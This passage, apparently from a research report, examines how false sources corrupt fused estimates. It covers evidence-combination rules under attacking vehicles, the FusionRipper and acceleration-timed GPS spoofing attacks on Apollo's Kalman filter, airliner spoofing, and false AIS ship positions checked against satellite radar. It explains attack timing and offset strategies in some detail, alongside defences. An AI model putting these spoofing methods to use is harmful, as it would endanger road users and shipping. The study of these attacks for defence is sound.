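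When a quarter of the vehicles were attackers of this kind, Dempster's rule did better than Yager's. It wrongly expelled 1.0 per cent of honest vehicles, compared with 7.8 per cent under Yager's, and caught nearly as many attackers. But it failed more abruptly. In 120 runs that covered four patterns of attack and nominal attacker shares of up to 30 per cent, the system ranked attackers as more trustworthy than honest vehicles 12 times under Dempster's rule and once under Yager's.

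If the authority is already certain that a vehicle is untrustworthy and a new rating gives a mass of 0.8 to "trustworthy", Dempster's rule discards that 0.8 as conflict, and the authority remains certain. Yager's rule moves the 0.8 to "unknown", so later ratings can restore the vehicle's reputation. In an intelligence system that updates its judgement daily using Dempster's rule, one false report accepted as certain could prevent any later evidence from changing that judgement.

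How the sources were weighted mattered more than which rule combined them. The simulated system compared each vehicle's ratings with the median rating from other witnesses and discounted vehicles whose ratings regularly deviated from it. Without this check, the system wrongly expelled 43 per cent of honest vehicles under Yager's rule. With it, the system held up until about a third of the vehicles were attackers. The limit is probably below one half because attackers need a majority only among the witnesses who rate a particular vehicle. Above this limit, the check penalised the honest minority.

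The system also penalized lies heavily. One lie about a critical event cut a vehicle's trust score from 0.8 to 0.265, and the vehicle needed 43 truthful reports about trivial events to recover. This works because other vehicles soon observe the same road and can expose the lie, whereas an intelligence agency may not learn for years, if ever, that a source lied.

In a test closer to military use, Ma and Liang (2024) simulated a swarm of reconnaissance drones in *Credible fusion of evidence in distributed system subject to cyberattacks*. Their method takes a weighted average of the evidence and combines that average with itself, much as Murphy's does, while neighbouring drones compare messages to find and exclude attackers. They assume that a deceptive drone sends the same message to all its neighbours and stays deceptive throughout. Comparing messages can expose a drone that tampers with the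 exchange, but probably not one that accurately transmits pictures of dummy tanks.

### Whether the inputs are to blame

Defenders of Dempster's rule, such as Rolf Haenni in 2005, reply that Zadeh's doctors were wrong to be so certain. Each gave no belief to the other's diagnosis, which means each considered it impossible. If two experts are infallible, and one rules out meningitis while the other rules out concussion, a tumour is the only possibility left.

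A small change to the inputs supports it. If each doctor moves 0.01 from their favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, the products are 0.0098 for meningitis, 0.0098 for concussion and 0.0001 for a tumour. The tumour's share falls from 100 per cent to half a per cent. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* makes a similar change and gets about 1 per cent. *DSmT*, a paper in favour of redistribution rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. That is true, but the modified problem is more realistic, since few honest sources can rule anything out completely.

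The defence is much weaker against a deceiver, who can be as overconfident as the rule allows. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a situation in which Dempster's rule is exactly right for two opposing sources. Each source either has decisive evidence and is correct, or has no information. Two contradictory sources cannot both have decisive evidence, so it is reasonable to discard that case. A deceiver is decisive and wrong, which this model assumes cannot happen.

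A designer can limit how extreme a source's report may be. If every report must lie between 5 and 95 per cent, a false source can divide the honest sources' combined odds of 81 by at most 19, which leaves the probability of a unit at 81 per cent. With limits of 1 and 99 per cent, the probability can fall to 45 per cent. Haenni's defence is therefore useful as an instruction to designers, but the protection comes from the limit, and two false sources can each divide the odds by the full amount.

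Another proposal is to reject the result whenever the conflict exceeds a set limit. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory justifies any particular limit, and asks why a conflict of 0.6999 should pass when 0.7001 fails. A deceiver who knows the limit can also stay below it. Suppose the honest evidence puts the probability of a unit at 70 per cent and the false source puts it at 1 per cent. The conflict is 0.696, just under a limit of 0.70, and the combined probability of a unit is 2 per cent. A deceiver who only wants to prevent an answer can send a report that pushes the conflict over the limit.

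### Choosing a rule for an intelligence system

Combining rules that limit a false source can lose accuracy when every source is honest. Three independent reports of 90 per cent together justify 99.9 per cent, but their median is only 90. Tammet and colleagues measured such losses in simulations with two honest sources, using a score that rewards accurate probabilities. When the sources had independent evidence, averaging lost 21 per cent of the best possible score. When the reports described two alternative situations, only one of which was real, averaging was exactly right, and multiplying odds scored worse than always answering 50 per cent.

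Tammet and colleagues also proved that, for two sources, averaging and multiplying always fall on the same side of 50 per cent. A trial that counted only correct yes-or-no answers at that threshold would show no difference between them. The two methods can disagree when the stakes require a different threshold. If a commander requires 95 per cent before a strike, two reports of 90 per cent are enough under multiplication but not under averaging.

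The right rule for an intelligence system therefore depends on how often an adversary controls a source, how many sources address the same question, and how much harm each kind of error does. An agency could estimate the effects from closed cases in which it later learned the truth. It would run each rule on the original reports, then replace one source's report at a time with the most harmful one the rule accepts, and compare the losses. It would still need to estimate how common deception is, and closed cases may understate this because an undiscovered deception looks like an ordinary success. None of these studies used intelligence data. Until someone runs such a comparison, the median or a trimmed mean is the safer choice where at least three comparable sources address the same question. With only two, discounting and limits on extreme reports can reduce the damage but cannot identify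 the false source.

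## Can a slowly changing false signal take over a fused position estimate?

A limit on extreme readings protects a system only if an adversary cannot move the reference point for that limit. Navigation software compares each new reading with its running position estimate. An adversary who shifts that estimate slightly with each reading also shifts the range of acceptable readings, and an uncompromised sensor's readings may eventually fall outside it.

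### How a navigation filter works

Most self-driving cars that combine position sensors do so with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of position and a measure of its uncertainty. The filter first predicts the car's new position using an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. It then corrects the prediction with readings from GPS and from software that matches lidar scans to a stored map. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that 14 of 18 papers on fused positioning at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used a Kalman filter.

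Each correction moves the estimate part of the way toward the new reading. In one dimension, the fraction is

K = P/(P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the reading. If the prediction is typically wrong by 1 metre and a GPS reading by 2 metres, K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A reading 3 metres ahead of the prediction then moves the estimate forward by 0.6 metres.

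Before making the correction, the filter applies an innovation test. The innovation is the difference between the reading and the prediction, and the filter rejects the reading if

innovation²/(P + R) > 3.841.

A genuine reading fails this test about one time in twenty. With the figures above, the limit is 4.4 metres, so a false reading 50 metres away has no effect, but one 4 metres away moves the estimate by 0.8 metres.

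A filter is easier to deceive when its predictions are more uncertain. If the prediction's typical error rises to 2 metres, K rises to 0.5 and the rejection limit to 5.5 metres. A single false reading can then move the estimate by up to 2.8 metres, compared with 0.9 metres before.

### How the filter comes to reject an honest sensor

A simplified filter with fixed weights and a fixed rejection limit of 3 metres shows what can go wrong. Suppose an adversary keeps a false GPS signal 1 metre ahead of the filter's estimate. The filter follows it with a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.2 metres of error at each step. The lidar reports the true position and has a weight of 0.3, so it removes 30 per cent of the existing error, e:

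new e = e + 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × e.

The error stops growing when the two effects balance, at 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 metres. The false signal passes every test, but the lidar limits the error it causes.

Now suppose that rain makes the lidar's readings less certain and its weight drops to 0.05. The error would level off at 0.2/0.05 = 4 metres, but it passes 3 metres after 24 steps. The lidar's reading is still correct, but it is now so far from the estimate that the filter discards it. From then on, the error grows by 0.2 metres a step without limit. Better weather does not stop this, because the filter no longer uses the lidar.

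### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues looked for this effect in Apollo's position filter, which is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres. They searched for the false GPS positions that would move the estimate furthest in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive recorded in California.

Fusion gave considerable protection. In 71 per cent of the stretches, even the most harmful signal the researchers found moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres. In simulated data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres. But in 14 per cent of the real stretches, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially, as it would have without a lidar. According to its logs, the filter had begun to reject the lidar positions. The researchers called this the take-over effect, and found that it was most likely when the filter's estimate and the lidar positions were both unusually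 uncertain.

An adversary outside the car cannot see those uncertainties, so the researchers' attack, FusionRipper, starts with a small, constant false offset and waits. If the car begins to drift in its lane, the filter is probably giving the false signal more weight than usual, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly. The car steers to correct an error that does not exist. On a local road, a deviation of 0.9 metres is enough to take the car off the road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

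The researchers tested the attack on six recorded drives, the Californian one and five from a Korean data set. The Korean recordings lacked the map that the lidar software needs, so the researchers gave the filter the car's true position as its lidar reading, which should have made the attack harder. Each attempt in the first, third and fourth rows below could last up to two minutes.

| Attack | Drives | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
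|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each drive | All six, lowest result | 97% | 91% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen on other drives | Five Korean drives, average | 84% | 81% |
| Constant offset only | Californian drive | 14% | 7% |
| Random offsets | Californian drive | 4% | 0.2% |

The second row is the fairest guide, because a real attacker would not know the best settings for a drive in advance.

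These success rates are compatible with the finding that fusion usually works. About 24 per cent of the ten-second stretches allowed an error of 0.9 metres. If the stretches were independent, a two-minute period would contain at least one such vulnerable stretch 96 per cent of the time. A filter can therefore resist a false signal most of the time and still fail against an attacker who can wait for a vulnerable stretch.

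The researchers altered recorded data and did not transmit false signals to a real car. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one they could obtain. They tested two others, but these were so inaccurate that random offsets usually defeated them too. In a simulation that ran the whole Apollo system, the attack made the car hit a road barrier and a traffic sign.

### The effect of the vehicle's motion

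Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the take-over effect and the inertial measurements, which suggested that the car's motion mattered little. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) challenged this conclusion in *The Ghost Navigator*. They simulated drives without sensor noise to isolate the effect of motion, and found that the filter gave GPS more weight as the car accelerated harder, so the same false signal caused a larger error. Higher speed also increased the error, while turning more sharply at a steady speed made little difference.

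Acceleration matters because the filter uses it to predict the car's next state. If the filter's estimate of which way the car is pointing is slightly off, its estimate of the acceleration's direction is off too, and the predicted velocity becomes less certain.

An adversary can use this to choose when to attack. FusionRipper has to test the filter and watch for drift, whereas anyone near the road can see a car pull away from a junction. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded Apollo data, with added errors in position and timing. Their attack took the car off the road in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 59.5 per cent for FusionRipper, and into the oncoming lane in 73.5 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent. It took an average of 17 seconds to move the car off the road, compared with 20 for FusionRipper. They started their own attack during one of six chosen periods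 of acceleration or cruising but started FusionRipper at random points, so the results show the value of good timing more than the value of a better false signal.

The researchers also made a real vehicle running Apollo hit the kerb on a closed road. But they inserted the false positions through software, and the vehicle could not exceed 4.5 metres per second, about 16 kilometres an hour. The evidence about higher speeds comes from simulations and recorded data.

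### False positions in airliners

Airliners have received false satellite signals in ordinary service. In September 2023, *Flights misled over position, navigation failure follows* (Zee, 2023) collected 20 crew reports, most from flights over Iraq. Zee runs OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in international flight operations. In most cases, false signals shifted the GPS position by 60 nautical miles and the inertial system soon became unusable too. An Embraer 190 pilot reported that two inertial systems updated by GPS had lost their position. One aircraft nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

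These sudden jumps show how a false position can make a system reject accurate instruments, but they are not evidence that a slow drift works against airliners. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) explains that the flight management computer stores the locations of ground radio beacons. Once it accepts a false position, it calculates that nearby beacons are too distant and rejects them. Some newer computers look for the source with the highest reported accuracy, and a spoofed GPS receiver can still report high accuracy.

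Whether spoofing affects inertial systems depends partly on definition. Honeywell Aerospace, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says in *Inertial reference systems and GPS spoofing* that it does not. Hammack's *Inertial Reference Systems*, another Honeywell article, claims only that spoofing does not disable the "Pure-IRS" position. That agrees with OPSGROUP's account. Many systems introduced since about 2010 calculate one position from inertial measurements alone and another that also uses GPS. A false signal can corrupt the second position, which newer flight computers select most often.

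A receiver's own checks may not detect false signals. The standard check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), leaves out one satellite at a time and looks for a result that differs from the rest. It can find one faulty satellite, but if all the signals are false but consistent with each other, no result will differ.

Spoofing can also cause position errors after the false signal ends. A receiver stores data on each satellite's orbit, and a spoofer can supply false orbit data with an expiry time in the future. After the aircraft leaves the area, its position may look correct until the affected satellites rise above the horizon, perhaps hours later. OPSGROUP considers this a plausible explanation for the erratic track of a flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024.

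In its July bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) warns of misleading positions later in a flight and of false terrain alarms, some of which have led to steep, uncoordinated climbs. Crews have no specific cockpit alert to distinguish jamming from spoofing. EASA advises them to check their position against aids that do not use satellites, and advises airlines to make sure certain backup systems do not rely on satellites either.

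### Which remedies work

An estimate that never uses satellite signals gives the system a reference the spoofer cannot move, but that reference can drift. If an inertial system drifts by one nautical mile an hour, a 60-mile jump is obvious, but a false signal that moves half a mile an hour could pass for ordinary drift. An airliner at cruising altitude can often tolerate an error that grows this slowly. For a car, a steady drift of one nautical mile an hour is about half a metre every second, enough to take it off the road in two seconds. The inertial estimate must also start from a true position. OPSGROUP notes that even a traditional, self-contained system will be wrong if the crew sets its starting position from a spoofed GPS receiver.

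Comparing readings over a longer period can expose a slowly changing false signal. In the simplified filter, the false signal is always 1 metre ahead of the estimate. If genuine readings have independent errors of typically 1 metre, the average of 25 should usually fall within 0.4 metres of the estimate. Testing that average would catch the false signal, even though each reading passes on its own. An adversary could keep the signal just under 0.4 metres ahead, but even with the weakened lidar, the error in the estimate would then settle at about 0.4 × 0.2/0.05 = 1.6 metres. The lidar readings would stay within the 3-metre limit, so the take-over would fail.

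The drawback is delay, because Apollo receives one GPS position a second and 25 readings take 25 seconds, longer than the attack by Zhang and colleagues needed on average. Reflections from tall buildings can also shift authentic GPS readings in one direction for some time and cause false alarms. When an alarm is correct, the filter has already used the false readings and must be reset to an older or independent estimate.

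Comparing GPS directly with lidar avoids using the corrupted estimate. In the simplified filter, when the lidar reaches the rejection limit, the false signal is 1 metre from the estimate but 4 metres from the lidar. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a check because they expect monitoring the filter's internal state to work poorly against gradual changes. But the comparison cannot identify which source is false, as the theorem on honest sensors implies. Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera that detects lane markings as a further check. They warn that an alarm alone could leave the car stopped on a motorway without a reliable position, and that using the camera to correct the position would create another fusion problem.

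A second GPS receiver may add little protection. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) spoofed two receivers together while keeping the apparent distance between them accurate to within about a metre on average. Comparing different kinds of sources is more promising. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) describes a check that compares satellite positions with onboard sensors and ground-based networks. It detected attacks within 5 seconds, with few false alarms, and improved detection accuracy by up to 24 to 58 per cent over existing methods. That would be fast enough to interrupt a typical attack on a car, but the check was tested for location services on off-the-shelf devices, and a car needs to detect much smaller errors. Authenticating satellite signals would make them harder to fake.

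Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested the defences they proposed. To find out whether those defences work, researchers would need to test them in several manufacturers' filters at normal road speeds, using live false signals on a closed site and an attacker who knows every check. They should report the largest error before an alarm and the number of false alarms per hour, because a designer can easily improve one by worsening the other.

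### Slow deception of an intelligence estimate

An intelligence system that tracks a ship or a convoy may use a similar filter, but its uncompromised sensors often report much less frequently than a car's lidar. Suppose an adversary controls a source that reports every minute, such as a ship's own position broadcasts, and a radar satellite passes twice a day. The frequent false reports lower the filter's estimated uncertainty, which narrows its rejection limit. When the radar image arrives, the ship's true position may be so far from the track that the filter rejects the detection or assigns it to another ship.

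Slowly changing false reports can also distort estimates of other quantities. If they raise the estimated number of tanks in a division by 5 per cent a month, each report looks reasonable beside the previous one, but after a year the estimate is 80 per cent too high. An accurate photograph showing the original number could then be mistaken for an error. The analysts who compared each day's reports with the previous day's before the 1973 war were similarly looking back over too short a period.

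Analysts have more time than a car does and can keep the original reports, so they can compare new evidence with a baseline from before the deception began. Comparing ten years of photographs exposed the disguised Soviet command posts at Chekhov and Sharapovo. Software could help by keeping rejected reports visible and counting them by source. If several rejected reports from one source all differ from the estimate in the same direction, either the source or the estimate is wrong, and an analyst should check both.

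## Do independent sensors expose false ship positions in practice?

Shipping is a good field test of whether one data source can expose false information in another. International rules require passenger ships and vessels over 300 gross tons to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that regularly broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course. A crew can falsify the broadcast position, but the ship still reflects radar and sunlight from its true location. Satellites image many of the same waters, and a crew cannot easily keep a 180-metre tanker out of a radar image.

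### Three ways an AIS position can be false

In the simplest case, a crew broadcasts a false position for its own ship. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-spoofing. The crew could switch AIS off instead, but insurers and ports treat silence as a sign of illicit trade. The Irregular Warfare Initiative says this is why crews have gradually moved from switching AIS off to falsifying their positions.

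A third party can also invent a track for a ship that is somewhere else. The organisers of some simulated sailing races did this, apparently without meaning harm, by feeding made-up yacht positions into a public website that collects AIS data from volunteers. The yachts then appeared in commercial data as if they were crossing the Atlantic, although none of them had transmitted anything.

In the third case, the crew is honest, but someone spoofs satellite navigation over a whole area. A ship's transponder then broadcasts the false position unless the ship's navigation software rejects it.

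When satellite navigation is spoofed, a ship's AIS broadcast is not a second source, because it only repeats the position that the receiver has calculated. Reports from fifty ships in the same spoofed area are not independent either, because a single transmitter may have deceived all of their receivers.

### Matching broadcasts to images

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published comparison of AIS with satellite radar. It uses images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites and 53 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2021. The work came from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors activity at sea.

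Their software first looks for ships in the radar image without using AIS. A metal hull is much brighter than the water around it, so the software marks any pixel whose brightness x satisfies

x > μ + nσ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the surrounding sea. The researchers set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then removes false detections and estimates each ship's length, with a typical error of 22 metres.

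The next step is to work out where each broadcasting ship should have been when the satellite passed. AIS messages rarely coincide exactly with an image, and a ship moving at 12 knots covers 3.7 kilometres in ten minutes. The researchers therefore used about ten billion past positions to map where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a message. They scored each possible pairing of a broadcast and a detection as

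score = p × L(detect) × L(match).

Here p is the probability that the ship was at the detected spot, L(detect) is the chance that the radar would have picked it up, and L(match) measures how well the estimated length agrees with the ship's recorded length. The software accepts the highest-scoring pairing, removes both members from the list, and repeats until no remaining score is high enough.

Optical images allow a similar comparison in clear daylight and show more detail. Radio transmissions provide another check, because small differences in when several satellites receive the same signal reveal where it came from. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the timing must be precise. Riviera, a maritime news outlet, notes that ships with AIS switched off can still be detected through their satellite communications and navigation radar.

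Radio location also works on the AIS signal itself, because the signal comes from the ship even when the crew enters a false position in the message. Shore antennas provide a crude version of this test. According to Global Fishing Watch (2023), 99 per cent of the messages they receive come from within 50 nautical miles, so if a message received on shore reports a position 400 miles away, that position is almost certainly false.

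The matching leaves several kinds of mismatch, and few of them have only one explanation.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| AIS track, but no ship in the image | Falsification by the crew or a third party; GNSS spoofing; a ship the radar missed | More images; where the AIS signal came from; whether nearby ships have moved too |
| Ship in the image, but no AIS track | A ship exempt from AIS; AIS switched off; poor reception; a ship that reports a false position elsewhere | Radio location; a search for missing ships of the same length |
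| Ship in the right place, but the wrong length | A borrowed identity; an error in the length estimate | A sharper image |
| One identity in two places | Falsification; two ships with the same identification number | Images of both places |
| Many unrelated ships jump together | GNSS spoofing | Images or radio location that show where the ships really are |

A missing AIS track is weak evidence of deception. Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels, and 21 to 30 per cent of other vessel activity, did not appear in public AIS data. Many of these vessels were not required to broadcast or were in areas of poor reception.

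An AIS track with no ship detected at the reported position is stronger evidence, but a single radar miss is not enough to show that the position is false. Suppose radar checks the reported positions of 10,000 large ships, 20 of which are false, and misses 5 per cent of ships that are really there. The check then flags the 20 false positions and about 500 true ones. If it flags only ships missed twice in a row, about 25 true positions remain. After three misses, about one remains, and a flagged position is 94 per cent likely to be false. This assumes that misses are independent, which may not hold for a ship anchored for weeks beside others. Global Fishing Watch's automated check similarly looks for ships over 80 metres long that radar repeatedly fails to detect.

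### False warships in 2021

The best-known false tracks came to light when the Swedish Navy told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that AIS positions showing nine of its vessels on manoeuvres in February 2021 were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch and the environmental group SkyTruth, then found a pattern in the structure of the false messages and searched a worldwide database for it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American or European, had track segments with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

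Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels with radar or optical images and found no ship at any of the suspect positions. When the same vessels were broadcasting normally, a ship appeared in the right place every time, so it is unlikely that the radar simply failed to detect them. In one image, the 100-metre survey ship USNS *Bruce C. Heezen* was missing from its stated position, while two fishing trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, were clearly visible nearby.

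The images were strong confirmation, but the tracks were already suspect because of the navy's denial and the message pattern. For many of the other vessels, no satellite had passed at the right time. One short track put the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters, and no image exists to check it. In another case, a much cheaper sensor, a live webcam, showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* at the dock in Odessa in June 2021 while AIS data showed it sailing to Sevastopol.

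### Tankers that report false positions

The initial discovery came from radar in early 2023. Global Fishing Watch's automated check flagged four tankers, each about 180 metres long, that were broadcasting positions in the western Black Sea. One of them, the *Tivy Gold*, was missing from 11 radar scenes that should have shown it, but appeared normally before and after. Antennas near the Kerch Strait, 400 miles to the north-east, were receiving signals from two of the tankers, and an antenna in the Russian port of Novorossiysk was receiving signals from a third.

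Finding the ships was harder than showing that their reported positions were false. The antenna's location narrowed the search for the *Ginza* to a few docks and anchorages, and a commercial satellite image showed a ship that closely resembled it at the Russian port of Taman. Analysts could not determine where the *Katsuyama* had been for more than a month, perhaps because the Kerch antenna stopped working in late March. The theorem on honest sensors describes this gap between detecting a false report and recovering the truth.

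A tanker that US forces seized in December 2025 had broadcast positions off Guyana from 27 October to 8 December. The broadcasts lasted six weeks, which left many chances to check them against satellite images. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) uses several optical satellite images to confirm that the positions were probably false, and cites an image from *The New York Times* that placed the tanker at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November.

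In a newer case, the reported positions were suspicious even without an image. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) says that on 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* reported two positions at once, one near the Bosporus and the other about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. The shipping data company Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea using identical devices to send false positions, six of which appeared simultaneously in two places. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, adds that the false positions all froze at 08:13 UTC and lacked the slight drift of a real ship at anchor.

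These falsifications were careless, and the AIS data alone could expose them. But two contradictory broadcasts do not show which position is true. If a device added a little random drift and silenced the genuine signal, it would remove both clues, and an independent image would matter much more.

### GNSS spoofing across 367,000 ships

Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the largest measurement of GNSS spoofing at sea, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for impossible movements that many ships shared. Unlike the radar studies, theirs did not use independent sensors to establish where the ships were.

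They first predicted each ship's next position with a Kalman filter. A report counted as anomalous if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They recorded an episode only when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a half-hour period were anomalous. They then drew a line from each ship's last normal position to its next normal one and looked for places where several ships' lines crossed.

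This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, and 31 areas where the anomalies clustered. The researchers found strong evidence of spoofing in 22 areas and only suggestive evidence in the other nine. Outside reports or known conflicts supported 13 of the 22, and the rest had distinctive patterns but no outside confirmation.

In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported track jumped onto a straight line. In January, the reported positions of other ships near Port Sudan had jumped onto a line at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. Independent receiver faults would be unlikely to produce such a close match.

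The evidence is weaker elsewhere. In the Gulf of Mexico, the strict rules identified 13 affected vessels at the peak, while counting every ship with at least one anomalous report gave 1,196. The Black Sea figures were 902 and 2,297, so the conclusion there depends much less on the threshold. The researchers reproduced the Gulf of Mexico event with public US data, which helps rule out a fault at one data supplier. But those data also came from AIS, so they do not show where the ships really were.

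Raymaker and colleagues distinguished GNSS spoofing from falsification by crews based on which ships were affected. A typical cluster included ships from 30 flag states and five types of vessel, and falsification across such a varied group would be very hard to coordinate. By contrast, the *Pirop* and the other tankers with identical devices were all sanctioned, and nearly all had recently moved to the Russian flag. The study also found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their own positions, depending on the threshold.

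The method misses displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference that affects only one ship. It also predicts positions from the same AIS data it is testing, so it would miss a false track that starts at the ship's true position and moves at a normal speed. The researchers rightly treat their total as a lower bound. They had no independent positions from on board the ships, so they could not calculate what share of spoofing they detected.

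*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a prototype that also relies on AIS alone, found similar patterns in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. It also flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data errors.

### The Strait of Hormuz

One of the 31 areas in the Georgia Tech study was the Strait of Hormuz, where spoofing lasted at least seven consecutive days more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that such monitoring could give early warning of conflict. This one example is weak evidence, since spoofing areas near the Canary Islands and in the Gulf of Mexico had no known connection to a conflict.

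The war made false positions much harder to interpret. Interference spread across the Persian Gulf, so a tanker with an impossible track might be a victim of it or might be using it as cover. Missing broadcasts were also ambiguous. In March 2026, a Greek shipowner sent at least five tankers through the strait with AIS switched off to avoid attack, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). An image could show where a ship was, but not why its broadcast was false or missing.

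Satellite images became scarcer in April, when US companies announced limits on high-resolution images of the region. In *Spoofed Tankers Are Flooding the Strait of Hormuz*, Samir Madani of the ship-tracking firm TankerTrackers told WIRED that his company was returning to older sources and buying information from other Western suppliers. Other analysts combined optical images, radar and radio signals. Analysts could still corroborate ship positions, but they had lost some of their best evidence.

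### Where the check fails

The most obvious limit is how often satellites pass overhead. During most of the period that Paolo and colleagues studied, the two Sentinel-1 satellites covered coastal waters about every six days, and parts of Europe about every two. A false track that lasts one day therefore has about a one-in-six chance of coinciding with a pass where passes are six days apart, and about a one-in-two chance where they are two days apart. Three consecutive misses, the number that made the earlier calculation convincing, would take about two weeks to collect at six-day intervals. A crew that knows the satellites' orbits could also broadcast its true position during each pass and false positions in between.

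Small boats are harder to detect. Paolo and colleagues' software found more than 95 per cent of vessels over 50 metres long, about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, and about 60 per cent of those between 15 and 20. It also did worse when ships were less than a kilometre apart.

Crowded water creates a second problem, because another ship may happen to be near the false position. Suppose there are ten ships of similar length without AIS per 1,000 square kilometres, and the software accepts any of them within 2 kilometres of the stated position as a match. The chance that it will find at least one match for a randomly chosen false position is then about 12 per cent. A deceiver can make a match much more likely by choosing a position in a busy anchorage.

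The check is weakest when a real ship poses as another. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes tankers that drift close to fishing vessels and exchange AIS identities with them. Radar should expose this trick, since a tanker is far too long to pass for a fishing boat. But two tankers of the same class could exchange identities without any mismatch in position or length. In 2024, TankerTrackers knew that one of two Russian tankers had delivered a cargo to the supertanker *Oxis*, but Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the two were essentially indistinguishable from above. More radar images would not settle which ship is which, because radar measures only location and size.

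Sharper images can help identify ships, but they usually have to come from a commercial supplier. A 180-metre tanker is about nine pixels long in Sentinel-1 images and 120 in the images that Airbus will supply to the data company Kpler under an agreement announced in October 2026. Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reports that the service will help distinguish deliberate falsification from interference, but the companies did not disclose its price or when it would be fully operational. Sentinel images are free, but much of the world's AIS data also comes from private companies. A supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and several apparently separate tracking products may rely on the same AIS feed. Anyone who buys satellite images through an intermediary could also receive forged ones.

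Intelligence analysts will often have a harder task than those who check ship positions. A ship is a bright object on a fairly uniform background, and its broadcast tells the analyst where and when to look. Tanks can hide under trees, and an intercepted message may give no location at all. The maritime cases therefore probably show corroboration working close to its best. The deceivers in these cases also controlled only the broadcast, and none of the crews tried to put a decoy hull at the false position.

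### How often false positions escape

The published figures measure parts of the check. Besides detection rates by ship length, Paolo and colleagues estimate from quiet waters far from shore that at most about 2 per cent of their radar detections were not vessels. Raymaker and colleagues ran their method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of vessels in the typical port and under 1 per cent in every port.

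There appears to be no published rate for how often the radar check links a detection to the wrong ship. Paolo and colleagues set their threshold for a match using an estimate of how many broadcasting ships should have appeared across all the images. That total can be right even if many individual matches are wrong, because missed matches and false ones can cancel out. The share of all false positions that the check exposes, which is the most important figure, is also missing. It cannot be calculated from the known cases, because those are the ones that analysts caught. Bergman told Nautilus that subtle manipulation by tankers is "mostly going undetected", but this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

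Researchers could measure the detection rate without having any ship broadcast a false position. They would copy old AIS data for ships whose true positions they know from images and onboard records. In the copy, they would replace some tracks with false ones that vary in length and in distance from the true tracks, and swap the identities of similar ships. They would then give the altered data to analysts who do not know which tracks are false. They should report the share of false tracks found, the time taken to find each one, and the number of ships wrongly flagged, with separate figures for crowded and open water.

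Such a trial would not show how common falsification is. To measure that, researchers would need to order images of randomly chosen ships, including ones nobody suspects. If 3,000 random checks found no false positions, the true rate would probably be below one in a thousand. Falsification is probably concentrated among sanctioned tankers, so researchers would need to sample those ships separately and more heavily.

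If two methods searched the same waters separately, existing data could be used to estimate how many false tracks both missed. Suppose radar exposed 60 false tracks, shore antennas exposed 50, and 30 were on both lists. Radar then caught 30 of the antennas' 50, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all false tracks, there were about 100 in total, of which the two methods together found 80 and missed 20. The true number would probably be higher, because a crew careful enough to evade one method is more likely to evade the other.

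## Do sources stay independent when they are read by the same AI model?

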